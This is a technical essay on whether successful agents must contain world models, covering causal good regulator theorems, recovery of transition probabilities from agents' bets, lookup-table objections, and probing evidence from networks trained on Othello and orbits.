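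### Decisions that affect the environment

The causal good regulator theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect any variable that influences the utility. Prediction, diagnosis and classification usually satisfy this assumption, but most control problems don't. Even a thermostat violates it, because switching on the boiler changes the room temperature, which the utility depends on. Richens and Everitt expected that they could relax the assumption, since they made it mainly to simplify the proofs.

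Ceriscioli and Mohan later dropped this assumption, but their workshop paper shows that the observer must then know more in advance, including which variables the decision directly influences, what else directly influences those variables, and all the probabilities involved. The agent must also be exactly optimal, though they said they were still working on agents with some regret.

Their example is an AI system that controls a lawn sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler can wet the grass. The system's goal is wet grass, but it incurs a penalty for using the sprinkler. An observer can infer from its decisions how the month affects the rain, provided the observer already knows how the sprinkler and rain affect the grass.

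An example shows why the observer needs this knowledge. Suppose wet grass adds 1 to utility and using the sprinkler subtracts 0.4. The sprinkler raises the chance of wet grass from 0.1 to 0.6 in one garden and from 0.4 to 0.9 in another. Its effect on the grass adds 0.5 to expected utility in both gardens, so an optimal system would make the same choices in each, even after any local intervention on the grass. An observer who saw only the system's policy could not tell which garden it was in.

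So the conclusion still holds for the rest of the environment, but the observer has to supply the direct effects of the agent's own action. This is a serious loss if a world model is meant to predict how the environment responds to what the agent does.

### Cases where the theorem fails

The conclusion would be false without the assumption that no single policy is best in all circumstances. This assumption excludes agents that should always do the same thing, and Richens and Everitt show that it also implies that the agent can't observe everything that influences its utility. A caretaker who can always see a perfectly accurate thermometer can guess correctly after any change to the window without knowing that the window matters. Like the wire that copies the state in Conant and Ashby's set-up, this caretaker doesn't need a causal model.

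The theorem covers only "almost all" decision problems because it has exceptions even when all of these assumptions hold. Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a case in which one variable affects only how widely a second one varies, and the utility is the decision plus the second variable. This is not a good example, because the largest available decision is always best, which already violates the assumption about policies.

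If the decision can be 1 or −1, changing the utility to the decision multiplied by the second variable would fix this. But the observer could then detect the first variable's influence by using a local intervention that turns every negative value of the second variable into zero. After this intervention, the second variable's average would depend on how widely it originally varied, and so would the best decision in a suitable mixture.

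A real exception is easy to construct. Suppose the caretaker gets a utility of 1 for guessing the storeroom's temperature correctly, plus a bonus if the garden is dry, regardless of the guess. The garden affects the utility, but no change to the garden would alter the best guess. The caretaker's policy therefore contains no information about what keeps the garden dry.

This exception requires the bonus to be exactly the same after either guess. If each bonus can be anything from 0 to 1, the possible pairs form a square, with the bonus after guessing "warm" along one side and the bonus after guessing "cold" along the other. The exceptions lie on the diagonal, which has no area, or *measure zero*, so a point chosen at random from the square has zero probability of landing on it. Richens and Everitt prove that the exceptions are solutions of certain polynomial equations, and that these solutions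 always form a set of measure zero.

This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, real decision problems are not picked at random from the square. People often care about things that have nothing to do with the decision at hand, and exact equality is then to be expected. Second, if the agent is allowed some regret, near-equality also creates exceptions. If the two bonuses differ by less than 0.05, a caretaker with a regret bound of 0.05 can ignore the garden. These cases form a band around the diagonal that covers almost 10% of the square.

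### Dalcy's analysis of the approximate theorem

Dalcy works through the mathematics in the LessWrong post *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model* and argues that the approximate theorem relies on three conditions that Richens and Everitt don't state. Dalcy allows that these conditions might follow from the stated ones. The problem seems fixable, at least in simple cases.

One condition is that an agent with small regret doesn't choose at random. Optimal agents almost never have a reason to, but a caretaker with a regret bound of 0.05 could do so and stay within the bound. When the window is shut and nobody touches the room, guessing "cold" one time in eight gives a regret of only 0.4/8 = 0.05. The guesses then have no sharp switching point, but an observer who could repeat each case could look for the point where the *majority* of guesses changes. If most guesses are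 wrong, the regret is more than half the better guess's advantage, so that advantage can be at most 0.1. The observer therefore gets the same range as for a deterministic caretaker with twice the regret bound, from 0.636 to 0.778.

Dalcy's next condition requires regret to be small for every observation the agent might make, not just on average. A doctor could misjudge every patient with a very rare symptom and still have low average regret. However, most of the proof uses shifts that hide all the agent's inputs, so there is only one case to consider. In the remaining steps, the inequality that Richens and Everitt end up using also follows from a limit on average regret.

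The last condition is that a small regret moves the switching points only slightly. The caretaker could switch back and forth several times between q = 0.679 and q = 0.75. With two possible decisions this is not a problem, because every switch falls within that range. With more decisions, the ranges can overlap, and it is less clear what an observer could infer.

A different problem, which Nayebi raises, is that the theorem assumes a limit on the agent's worst regret, a much stronger requirement than a limit on its average regret. This matters for trained systems, because training usually reduces average error. A medical AI with an excellent average over many wards could still fail completely on the one where the inflammation was suppressed. Nayebi recovers a causal model from a limit on average regret, and allows the agent to choose at random. But the result applies to agents that pursue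 many goals over several steps, and it limits only the average error of the recovered model.

### What the theorem supports about real agents

No real agent is robust to every local intervention, but the proof handles one causal link at a time, so we can apply it to individual links. Suppose an agent would choose well, without further practice, after every described change needed to isolate a particular link and the links that connect it to the agent's utility. Then we can estimate that link's strength from the agent's policy, as long as the link affects utility by clearly more than the agent's regret. This holds however the agent was built or trained, and whether or not it stores the link internally.

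For example, suppose a medical AI decides which patients on a ward to monitor. If it would decide correctly no matter what proportion of the patients had had their inflammation suppressed, its policy must encode whether inflammation damages the heart.

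## Do agents that act over time also need a model?

The causal good regulator theorem covers a single decision, but animals and robots act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation they face next. Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about agents that act this way, pursuing many different goals in one environment whose rules don't change. The theorem limits the error of the model that we can compute from the agents' choices.

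### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent takes one of several actions, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. Anyone who knows all of these *transition probabilities* can simulate the environment. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of these probabilities. They assume that the agent always sees the current state, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

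Suppose a robot works in a building where the door from the hall to the study sticks. Each time the robot pushes the door, it gets through with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays in the hall. This probability is one entry in the list.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. These can be combined into a sequence, such as reaching the hall and pushing the door, then being in the study at the next step, then returning to the hall eventually. The *depth* of a goal is the number of items in the sequence. A goal may also offer alternatives, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely each plan is to work.

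The agent's policy determines its action from the goal and everything that has happened so far. The *failure rate*, δ, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes that the same δ applies to every goal up to some depth n.

### How a first action becomes a bet

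To measure the door's probability, an observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- ring a bell first, and then get through the door at most k times in ten pushes;
- flash a lamp first, and then get through more than k times in ten pushes.

The robot's first action commits it to one alternative. Afterwards it can always return to the hall for another push, so its chance of success depends only on the door. The number of times it gets through has the same distribution as the number of heads in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

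| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Flash the lamp |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Flash the lamp |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Ring the bell |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Ring the bell |

As k rises, an optimal robot switches from the lamp to the bell at k = 7. From this, the observer can infer that the door's probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range. The observer could work out the rest of the list by using similar goals for every other state, action and outcome.

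A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the less likely alternative if that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, which makes the observer's estimate less precise.

Like the mixing probability in the storeroom example, k gives the observer a scale for measuring what the agent's choices imply. The robot has to bet before it pushes the door, so it cannot discover the probability during the task, and its policy must reflect that probability from the start.

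### How accurate is the recovered model?

For a transition with probability p, the theorem states that the error of the recovered probability is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each push adds two items to the sequence and the first action adds one, so fifty pushes correspond to a depth of 101.

| Transition probability | Depth | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
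| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

In the third row, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible reveals as much as a perfect one, provided its goals are about ten times as deep. This is because, in a long series of pushes, the proportion of successes is very likely to be close to the true probability. Unless k is near the expected number of successes, one alternative is almost certain and the other almost impossible, so even an unreliable agent has to choose the right one.

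In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability itself. If the door opened only once in a hundred pushes, a robot that expected to push it fifty times would do best to bet that the door would never open. An observer would then estimate the probability as zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited skill or short horizons need to learn only the more common transitions.

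The assumption about goals is stronger than the proof needs. The proof uses only about one goal for each value of k to measure a transition, and Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also be enough. General agents don't perform equally well at everything, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) links each transition to the goals that test it. Good performance on those goals then supports a conclusion about that transition alone.

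*General agents need world models*, a conference presentation of the same work by Richens, Abel and colleagues, concludes that there is no model-free path to human-level AI. The theorem supports this in the sense that any training method that produces such an agent must supply as much information as a world model contains. But a method that never builds an explicit predictor could still supply that information, so the theorem doesn't show that model-free training must fail.

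### A test with 20 states and 5 actions

Richens and colleagues tested their approach in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents estimated the transition probabilities from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour and planned with these estimates. The recovery method had access only to the agents' choices. It used simpler bets than the ones above, such as whether a given number of successes in a row was more likely than a given number of failures in a row.

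When goals allowed up to 50 repetitions, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. Raising the limit to 600 lowered these figures only to 0.155 and 0.031. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates, which further questions could not correct.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But their average failure rates were low enough for the method to work, and the average error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem suggests.

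The size of the errors is harder to judge because the paper describes them as averages over all combinations of state, action and next state. For each state and action, the 20 probabilities add up to 1, so an observer who guessed zero for all of them would have an average error of only 0.05. The trends are therefore better evidence than the figures. The agents also had explicit models from the start, so the test shows that the method can recover a model, but not that agents trained without a model acquire one.

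### Agents that care only about the next step

The theorem does not extend to agents whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues also proved that such an agent's policy cannot be used to bound any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal.

Suppose the robot only has to be in the study at the next step, and it can push the door with its arm or with its base. It should use its arm if that is more likely to work, whether the chances are 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.02 and 0.01. An observer who knows the best action for every possible set of target states can therefore rank the actions, but cannot tell how likely any of them is to succeed.

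The caretaker in the storeroom also made one-step decisions, but those revealed exact probabilities because the observer could mix the unknown chance with a known one. The robot's one-step goals involve no known chance. When its goals are longer, repeated attempts provide a scale for measuring the unknown chance.

### Why many goals require less causal knowledge than many environments

The transition probabilities contain some causal information, because they give the effects of the agent's own actions. But as with the storeroom's records, the probabilities for two variables at the same moment are usually consistent with either one influencing the other.

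The agent can plan for every goal without knowing the direction, because the goals involve only its own actions and the states that follow. It needs the direction only to handle domain shifts, such as someone else screwing the window shut. If the agent could screw the window shut itself, the results of doing so would already be in the list, and it would have to know them to plan well.

Richens and colleagues suggest that abilities might form a hierarchy like Pearl's, in which handling new goals requires less causal knowledge than handling new environments. They leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs to succeed across goals.

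### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If a robot may choose at random, an observer can recover the transition probabilities from its choices only when its failure rate is below 0.5. A robot that tossed a coin between the bell and the lamp could always succeed at least half as often as the best robot, whatever the door was like, and an observer would learn nothing about the door from its choices. Even below 0.5, the observer's estimates are less accurate than for a robot that doesn't choose at random. For a transition probability of 0.5, fifty pushes and a failure rate of 0.2, the error is at most about 0.13, compared with 0.079 without random choice.

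The extension to hidden states is more surprising. Suppose the robot is blind, so every room seems the same to it. After its first action, it can move at random. Since it has no deadline, it will eventually push the door from the hall as many times as the goal requires, even if it never knows when it has done so. It is therefore as likely to succeed as a robot with perfect sight.

Cifuentes points out that the agent reasons only at the first step, when it works out which alternative is more likely. The goals therefore test how well the agent judges likelihoods much more than how skilfully it moves. A time penalty could make the result false, because moving at random would no longer be optimal. The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the real states. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, a blind robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the door.

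This makes the original theorem less surprising too. An agent that reliably makes good bets about a door needs information about the door, and the theorem's goals include bets about every transition. How much the theorem implies about real agents depends on how often ordinary tasks contain such bets. Some clearly do, like the maintenance robot's task, where it must choose between attempting a repair and looking for an engineer.

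The original goals combine a huge number of possible sequences, but Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are sufficient. Suppose the robot would rather bet on getting through the door three times in a row than on failing at the first push, but would rather bet on failing at the first push than on getting through four times in a row. If the robot is optimal and p is the probability that it gets through on any one push, then p³ is at least 1 − p, and p⁴ is at most 1 − p. These two choices therefore show that p is between 0.682 and 0.724.

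### Average performance and memory

Nayebi replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret over a family of bets. Some bets affect this average much more than others. If an event has a probability of 0.75, the right bet wins 75% of the time and the wrong one 25%, so an agent that always makes the wrong bet has a regret of 1 − 0.25/0.75, or about 0.67. If the probability is 0.51, the same agent has a regret of only about 0.04.

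In general, if the probability differs from 0.5 by a *margin* m, and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, its regret is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong about clear-cut bets, but the agent can still guess when the chances are nearly even. If every bet has a margin of at least 0.25 and the average regret is 0.05, the agent makes the wrong bet at most 7.5% of the time.

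When the agent sees the whole state, the upper bound on the average error of the recovered transition probabilities has two parts. One part shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The other is proportional to the average regret and doesn't shrink with more attempts, because an agent could be completely wrong about a few transitions and still have a low average regret.

When part of the state is hidden, Nayebi's bets are about future observations instead. The agent says whether it expects to observe a certain event after a prescribed series of actions, and the environment then carries out those actions. Facts that never affect what the agent could observe therefore don't affect the bets.

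In this setting, Nayebi proves a result about memory. Suppose the robot's door looks the same every morning but swells after rain. The door opens with probability 0.75 after a dry night and 0.25 after a wet one. If the robot heard the rain but kept no record of it, its memory is the same after a wet night as after a dry one, so it must bet the same way, or with the same probabilities, after both. However it divides its bets, its chances of being wrong in the two cases add up to 1. On average it is wrong half the time, and its regret is at least 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.33.

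Suppose 30% of the evaluation consists of cases like this, where the robot's memory merges two histories that call for opposite bets with margins of at least 0.25. Its average regret is then at least 0.3 × 0.33 ≈ 0.1. A robot with lower average regret must distinguish more of these histories.

Wentworth's memory argument assumed an optimal regulator with the smallest possible memory. Nayebi needs neither assumption but reaches a weaker conclusion, because the memory may also contain any amount of irrelevant detail. The evaluation must also include confident bets in both directions. If the door nearly always opened, a robot could do well by betting every day that it would open, much as the best regulator of the disconnected dial always takes the same action.

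A robot can keep the two kinds of night apart without knowing the exact probabilities. It could bet correctly on the door after every dry night without distinguishing a chance of 0.6 from one of 0.9. Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to such bets are not enough, in general, to recover the probabilities.

Nayebi recovers them by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varying that chance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries and the storeroom mixtures use the same principle. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, the typical error is at most 0.05 if the agent has no regret, and at most 0.15 if its average regret is 0.01.

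### Agents that have to work out where they are

Nayebi's agent faces one environment with hidden parts. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers an agent that may be in any of several environments and is not told which. Suppose that in two of them, good policies pass through the same state but need different actions there. The paper proves that if an agent is close enough to optimal in both, its memory on reaching that state must usually differ between the two environments.

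The test environment, ForkWorld, is a corridor that leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The goal specifies which arm to take. There are two versions: a normal one, where the "up" and "down" controls work as expected, and one where they are swapped. Nothing in the corridor shows which version the agent is in, but it can find out by entering an arm and seeing where it ends up.

| Agent | Success rate |
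|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Short record of recent states and actions | 88% |
| Recurrent network that sees states | 75% |
| Recurrent network that sees states and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but receives the version | 100% |
| Recurrent network that also receives the version | 78% |

A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next. An agent that always chose the same arm would succeed half the time. The agent without memory did worse than that because the two versions had conflicting effects on its training, and it often wandered near the fork until time ran out. The recurrent network scored only 78% even when it was told which version it faced, so its failures probably had more to do with training than with missing information.

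The researchers also tried to predict the version from the agents' internal activity at the fork. They could not do this for any agent they examined on its first visit. After an agent had entered an arm and returned, the predictions were 97% to 100% accurate for agents with memory and no better than chance for the agent without it.

One bit of memory is enough to distinguish the two versions. The rest of the knowledge, such as which control to use in the swapped version, can be in the fixed rules that use the memory. The paper proves that a model of the local transitions can be decoded from memory, but only if the memory is sufficient to predict the values of a rich set of goals about the next state. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion, because those values are averages over the same transition probabilities that the decoder must produce.

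### How much does one goal reveal?

Many agents have only one goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the either-or goals unnatural and ask how much we can learn about the environment from a policy that is optimal for a single reward. They assume that the reward depends only on the state, that at least two states have different rewards, and that the agent maximises its reward over time. The policy assigns one action to each state, so n states and m actions give mⁿ possible policies.

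The optimal policy provably carries n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free transition probabilities, because the 20 probabilities for each state and action must sum to 1. The policy therefore carries about one fortieth of a bit per free probability.

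The proof starts from a *uniform prior*, which treats every possible list of transition probabilities as equally likely. If one action is best in some state, swapping its transition probabilities with another action's makes the other action best. Every environment where one policy is optimal therefore has a counterpart where another policy is optimal, so each of the mⁿ policies is optimal in an equal share of the environments. Ties have zero probability. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of the original range, which gives n log₂ m bits of information.

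An example with two states and two actions shows what these bits describe. Suppose only one of the states gives a reward. In each state, the best action is the one more likely to lead to the rewarded state, so the policy gives us one comparison per state, or two bits in total, but none of the four free probabilities. As with the robot's one-step goals, we learn which action is better but not how good either one is.

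This 46 bits is also the total amount of information in the policy itself. Under the uniform prior, all 5²⁰ policies are equally likely to be optimal, so specifying one takes about 46 bits. The environment determines which policy is optimal, so all of that information is about the environment.

The result is the same for every policy, including one that takes the same action in all 20 states. Learning that this constant policy is optimal gives us 46 bits of information about the environment, because in nearly all environments some other policy would be better. But an installer could have given a robot the same policy without knowing anything about the building, so the policy is informative only to someone who knows that it is optimal.

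The result also depends on the prior. Harwood and colleagues show that it doesn't have to be uniform, as long as relabelling the actions leaves it unchanged. But real observers often already have some idea which action is better. If there are two actions and we are already 90% sure which is better in a given state, finding out gives us only 0.47 bits on average, instead of 1. The result also requires the policy to be exactly optimal, deterministic and independent of the past. Harwood and colleagues list near-optimal policies as an open problem.

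### Agents that store values

Some agents store more than their choices. Q-learning, a common method in reinforcement learning, stores a *Q-value* for each action in each state. This is the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action and then follows its policy, with later rewards usually counting for less.

Correct Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which each action's Q-value equals the average worth of the possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities. A state's worth is the reward for reaching it plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Q-learning finds the Q-values from experience of the environment. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, instead find the transition probabilities from the Q-values.

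Suppose an action can lead to room A, B or C. For one goal, these rooms are worth 10, 6 and 2, and the agent stores a Q-value of 6 for the action. The action must lead to B if the environment involves no chance, but otherwise it might lead to A half the time and C half the time. A Q-value for a second goal can determine the probabilities. If the rooms are worth 0, 8 and 4 for that goal and the stored value is 5, the only probabilities that fit both values are 0.25 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C.

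Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment without chance, the Q-values for one goal almost always determine all the transitions. The exceptions include mazes where two squares are equally far from the exit and so have the same value. If the environment involves chance, the Q-values for as many goals as there are states are almost always enough. But for any number of states from four upwards, there are some environments that we cannot identify from a single goal, even if we know the Q-values for every policy and every discount rate.

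Other experiments tested agents in environments with infinitely many states. One agent controlled a simulated arm with two joints and trained on just four goals, all about the position of the arm's fingertip. The agent's Q-values were inaccurate, but the model recovered from them was very accurate. New policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal in the original simulation, even for goals about how fast the joints should move. Across networks of different sizes, the agents that performed better also had more accurate recovered models.

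In another test, a car had to build up speed to climb a hill. One agent was trained on position goals and another on speed goals, yet the models recovered from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true environment. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different aims can learn similar models. However, the two models also shared most of their errors, which suggests that something common to both cases, such as the training set-up or the recovery method, partly shaped the result.

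Q-values reveal more than choices because they record how good each action is, not just which is better. But to use them, an observer has to read the agent's stored values, not just watch its behaviour.

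## Does a model recovered from behaviour have to exist inside the agent?

Most of the results so far concern an agent's behaviour, that is, its preferences, bets or policy. The claim that successful agents have internal models is about what produces that behaviour. An agent could behave as if it had a model, and that model could even be recoverable from its behaviour, without any part of the agent playing the role of a model.

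### Being describable as a believer

An observer can fit beliefs even to a robot that acts at random by treating it as indifferent between all outcomes. Savage's axioms exclude total indifference, but philosophers have objected that an agent could satisfy all the axioms without having the beliefs his theorem assigns to it.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compare such an agent to a bank machine. We can represent the machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, after a blow to the head, acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences between actions stay the same. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and believes a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem uses only his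 preferences, so it assigns him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow.

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences can also fit beliefs that are not probabilities. The household that gives a cold night a probability of 0.7 and a mild night 0.3 could instead have degrees of belief of 0.49 and 0.09, which don't add up to 1. If it takes the square root of each number before weighting the utilities, it will make the same choices. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* asks whether such alternatives describe different minds or are just different notations, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Choices alone can't settle this, because a controller that stored 0.49 and calculated a square root every night would run the boiler on the same nights as one that stored 0.7, even though the two would work differently inside.

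Even if we insist on probabilities, the choices may not determine them. Once the weather could change how much an outcome was worth, the household's choices about the boiler also fitted other probabilities. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990 that this is a general problem. Meacham and Weisberg suggest that people's utilities probably depend on the state of the world in this way.

A defender of as-if models could reply that beliefs are whatever makes an agent's behaviour interpretable, a view close to Dennett's. If so, the story about Holmes may be impossible, because someone who reliably protects Irene Adler cannot really want her to be in danger. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this adds a link between preference and belief that the theorem doesn't supply, and that the evidence counts against such a close link. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still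 rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. Beliefs also affect what people fear, remember and say, so choices are only part of the evidence for them.

The reply may be correct about what belief is, but it doesn't support the claim that agents contain models. If having a belief requires only that attributing it to the agent predicts the agent's behaviour well, then an agent can have beliefs whatever its parts are doing.

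### A table with the right answers

Recoverable models are less open to these objections, because they must be approximately true of the environment. An observer can't recover one from a robot that acts at random. But the model might still exist only in the observer's calculations.

The heating controller, with its stored list of starting times, was a simple case. The storeroom caretaker could likewise be replaced by someone with a printed table. Suppose the table gives the best guess for every mixture of shutting the window and chilling the room, in steps of 0.01. If a new caretaker reads out the guess from the nearest row, the regret never exceeds 0.007. With similar tables for the other interventions, the new caretaker's guesses would let an observer recover the whole causal model almost exactly. Yet the new caretaker never predicts anything about windows or temperatures, and may not know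 what the table is for.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* gives a similar example. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a stored list, but calling that list a model of the game would be unhelpful. The paper therefore bases its definition of a world model on a network's internal workings rather than its accuracy.

Whoever worked out the caretaker's table presumably used a model, so the model may be in the process that produced the agent and not in the agent itself. Similarly, if someone programs a computer to break into thousands of others the next day, the computer will seem from outside to carry out a clever plan, although only the programmer did any planning.

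Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model for anything in particular, such as planning. The theorem does not show what the agent knows about its environment either. They also explain how to recover an agent's own view of the world, which may be mistaken. If we assume that the agent is nearly optimal by the standards of its own world model, the same proof recovers that model instead of the true one. But this assumes that the agent has a world model, which is the point in dispute.

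### How big would the table be?

The obvious objection to lookup tables is that they quickly become too large. If a robot's best action depends on its last ten observations, and each observation can take 20 values, the table needs 20¹⁰ rows, or about 10 trillion. With twelve observations, it needs about 4,000 trillion.

Filling the table from experience would also take too long. A robot that met a million new histories every second would need about four months to see all the histories of ten observations once, and about 130 years to see all the histories of twelve. A real robot would meet only a tiny fraction of them. If it still acts well in situations it has never met, it can't be relying on a row for each one.

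*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates how short a lookup table can be. Suppose we test a program on 1,000 inputs, and all the inputs and correct outputs are different. A table has to store 2,000 distinct entries. Even with the most efficient code, each entry takes about log₂ 2,000 ≈ 11 bits on average, so the table needs about 22,000 bits. If a program of 10,000 bits gives all 1,000 correct answers, it can't be a lookup table. This inference requires knowing the program's length as well as its behaviour, because behaviour alone can never rule out a large enough table.

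If we rule out a pure table, we still don't know what the program does instead. It might compute a different function that happens to give the same answers on the inputs tested, or it might combine calculation with a small table. For example, a program can square the last digit of any whole number by dividing by 10, keeping the remainder and looking up the answer in a list of ten squares. Such a program uses a regularity in the task, but it is far from a world model.

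### The agent-like structure problem

Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, asks for a theorem showing that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process, each as a distinct subsystem. The probability should approach 1 as the system grows larger or more powerful. The search process, for instance, should receive a description of a problem, return a plan, and otherwise exchange almost no information with the rest of the system. He gives "zero credit" to theorems that show only that a system behaves as if it had these parts, and he includes the standard coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem among them.

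A commenter on the post doubted that good agents need to separate modelling from planning so cleanly, and described an agent that starts with a rough plan and repeatedly improves it against sampled guesses about the world. In the long run, this agent should reach the same plan as one that first worked out what the world was like, but it never stores an overall picture of the world. It would generally need more computation, so the commenter thought it would be interesting to show that the most efficient agents have to keep modelling and planning separate.

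Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tries to make the idea precise. His procedure runs every policy in some class in every environment in some class, then discards the policies that perform badly or whose descriptions are too long. The length limit removes lookup tables. He hopes that as the policies run for longer and the performance requirement rises, the remaining policies will look more and more like agents, with a world model, a planner and a representation of what they value. Ideally, a theorem would give the minimum amount of agent structure a network must contain, given its size, running time and performance.

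Short policies can also succeed without any of these parts. In a maze without loops, a policy of always following the left-hand wall reaches the exit every time. It is far shorter than a table of mazes, but it contains no map. Altair concludes that the class of environments must be diverse enough that such rules fail. The limit on length must also be loose enough to allow a policy that performs well.

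Nobody has yet proved a theorem of this kind. Altair says his version is not even a conjecture, because he has not defined most of the terms, including "agent structure". *Agent structure problem* calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture", and LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, a page last edited in March 2026, still presents it as a question. The arguments about size and data make pure tables implausible for agents in complicated environments, but they don't show that the best compact policy has a separate world model, or that training would find the most compact policy.

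### Do evolution and training produce such agents?

Applying the theorems to real agents also requires assuming that selection produces the kind of agents the theorems describe. Selection usually chooses among existing agents, while regret compares an agent with the best possible one. If all the competing agents share a fault, the winner can still have high regret.

Selection also acts only on behaviour in situations that arise. Newly hatched sea turtles find the water by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach is usually over the sea. Where street lights shine behind the beach, many crawl inland. Evolution produced a policy with low regret on the beaches where turtles evolved, but the causal good regulator theorem assumes low regret after a large set of changes, including ones that move the light.

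Richens and colleagues suggest how nature might have produced agents like those in their theorem. The theorem's goals resemble simple choices between two routes. An animal that risked death by choosing badly would have no chance to practise, so it would have to choose well the first time. This reasonably explains why animals need some advance knowledge, but danger can only select for good choices between the routes that animals actually face. The theorem also requires the agent to choose well when the goal is to cross a river at most seven times in ten attempts, and predators don't select for that ability.

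Training can cover a much wider range of tasks than an animal meets in its life. But it mostly rewards good average performance, and the agents that Richens and colleagues trained still failed completely at some goals. If a few simple tasks are enough to require a model, as Richens and colleagues expect, then whether a trained agent needs one depends largely on whether its training includes tasks of that kind. Researchers can test this by training similar networks on different data and looking for models inside them.

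### Evidence for and against models in trained networks

The network trained on Othello moves was the best-known early evidence of an internal model, because changing its representation of the board changed its predictions to match. However, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that found "bags of heuristics" in such a network instead of a coherent model.

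Their own study tests how a network generalises from a little new data. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational forces on the planets of our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. It predicted the remaining forces poorly. When they trained it on the strength of the force in many solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its answers, they found a different nonsensical law for each of five samples. When they did the same with a comparison model that directly received the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, they found the correct law every time.

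The results for Othello were also weak. The researchers gave every board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained networks to predict the labels from a few examples. A network that used the board when learning should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer already trained on Othello games scored 0.703, and one that had never seen Othello before scored 0.708. The networks trained on Othello games tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves, and a network doesn't need to distinguish such boards to predict a legal move.

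Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that fairly small changes in design can alter what a network learns about orbits. They traced part of the earlier failure to the division of each coordinate into 7,000 symbols. The network had to learn from scratch which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it did this badly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

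They then varied how many past positions the network had access to, and used *probes* to look for different quantities inside it. A probe is a simple linear formula that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity. A score of 1 means a perfect estimate.

| Past positions available | Score for gravitational force | Score for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
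| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the network represented forces, as Newton did. With a hundred, it represented the dimensions of the ellipse, as Kepler did, and its predictions were more accurate. If we had selected networks only for accurate prediction on these orbits, we would have chosen the Keplerian one. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data. The probes show that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it.

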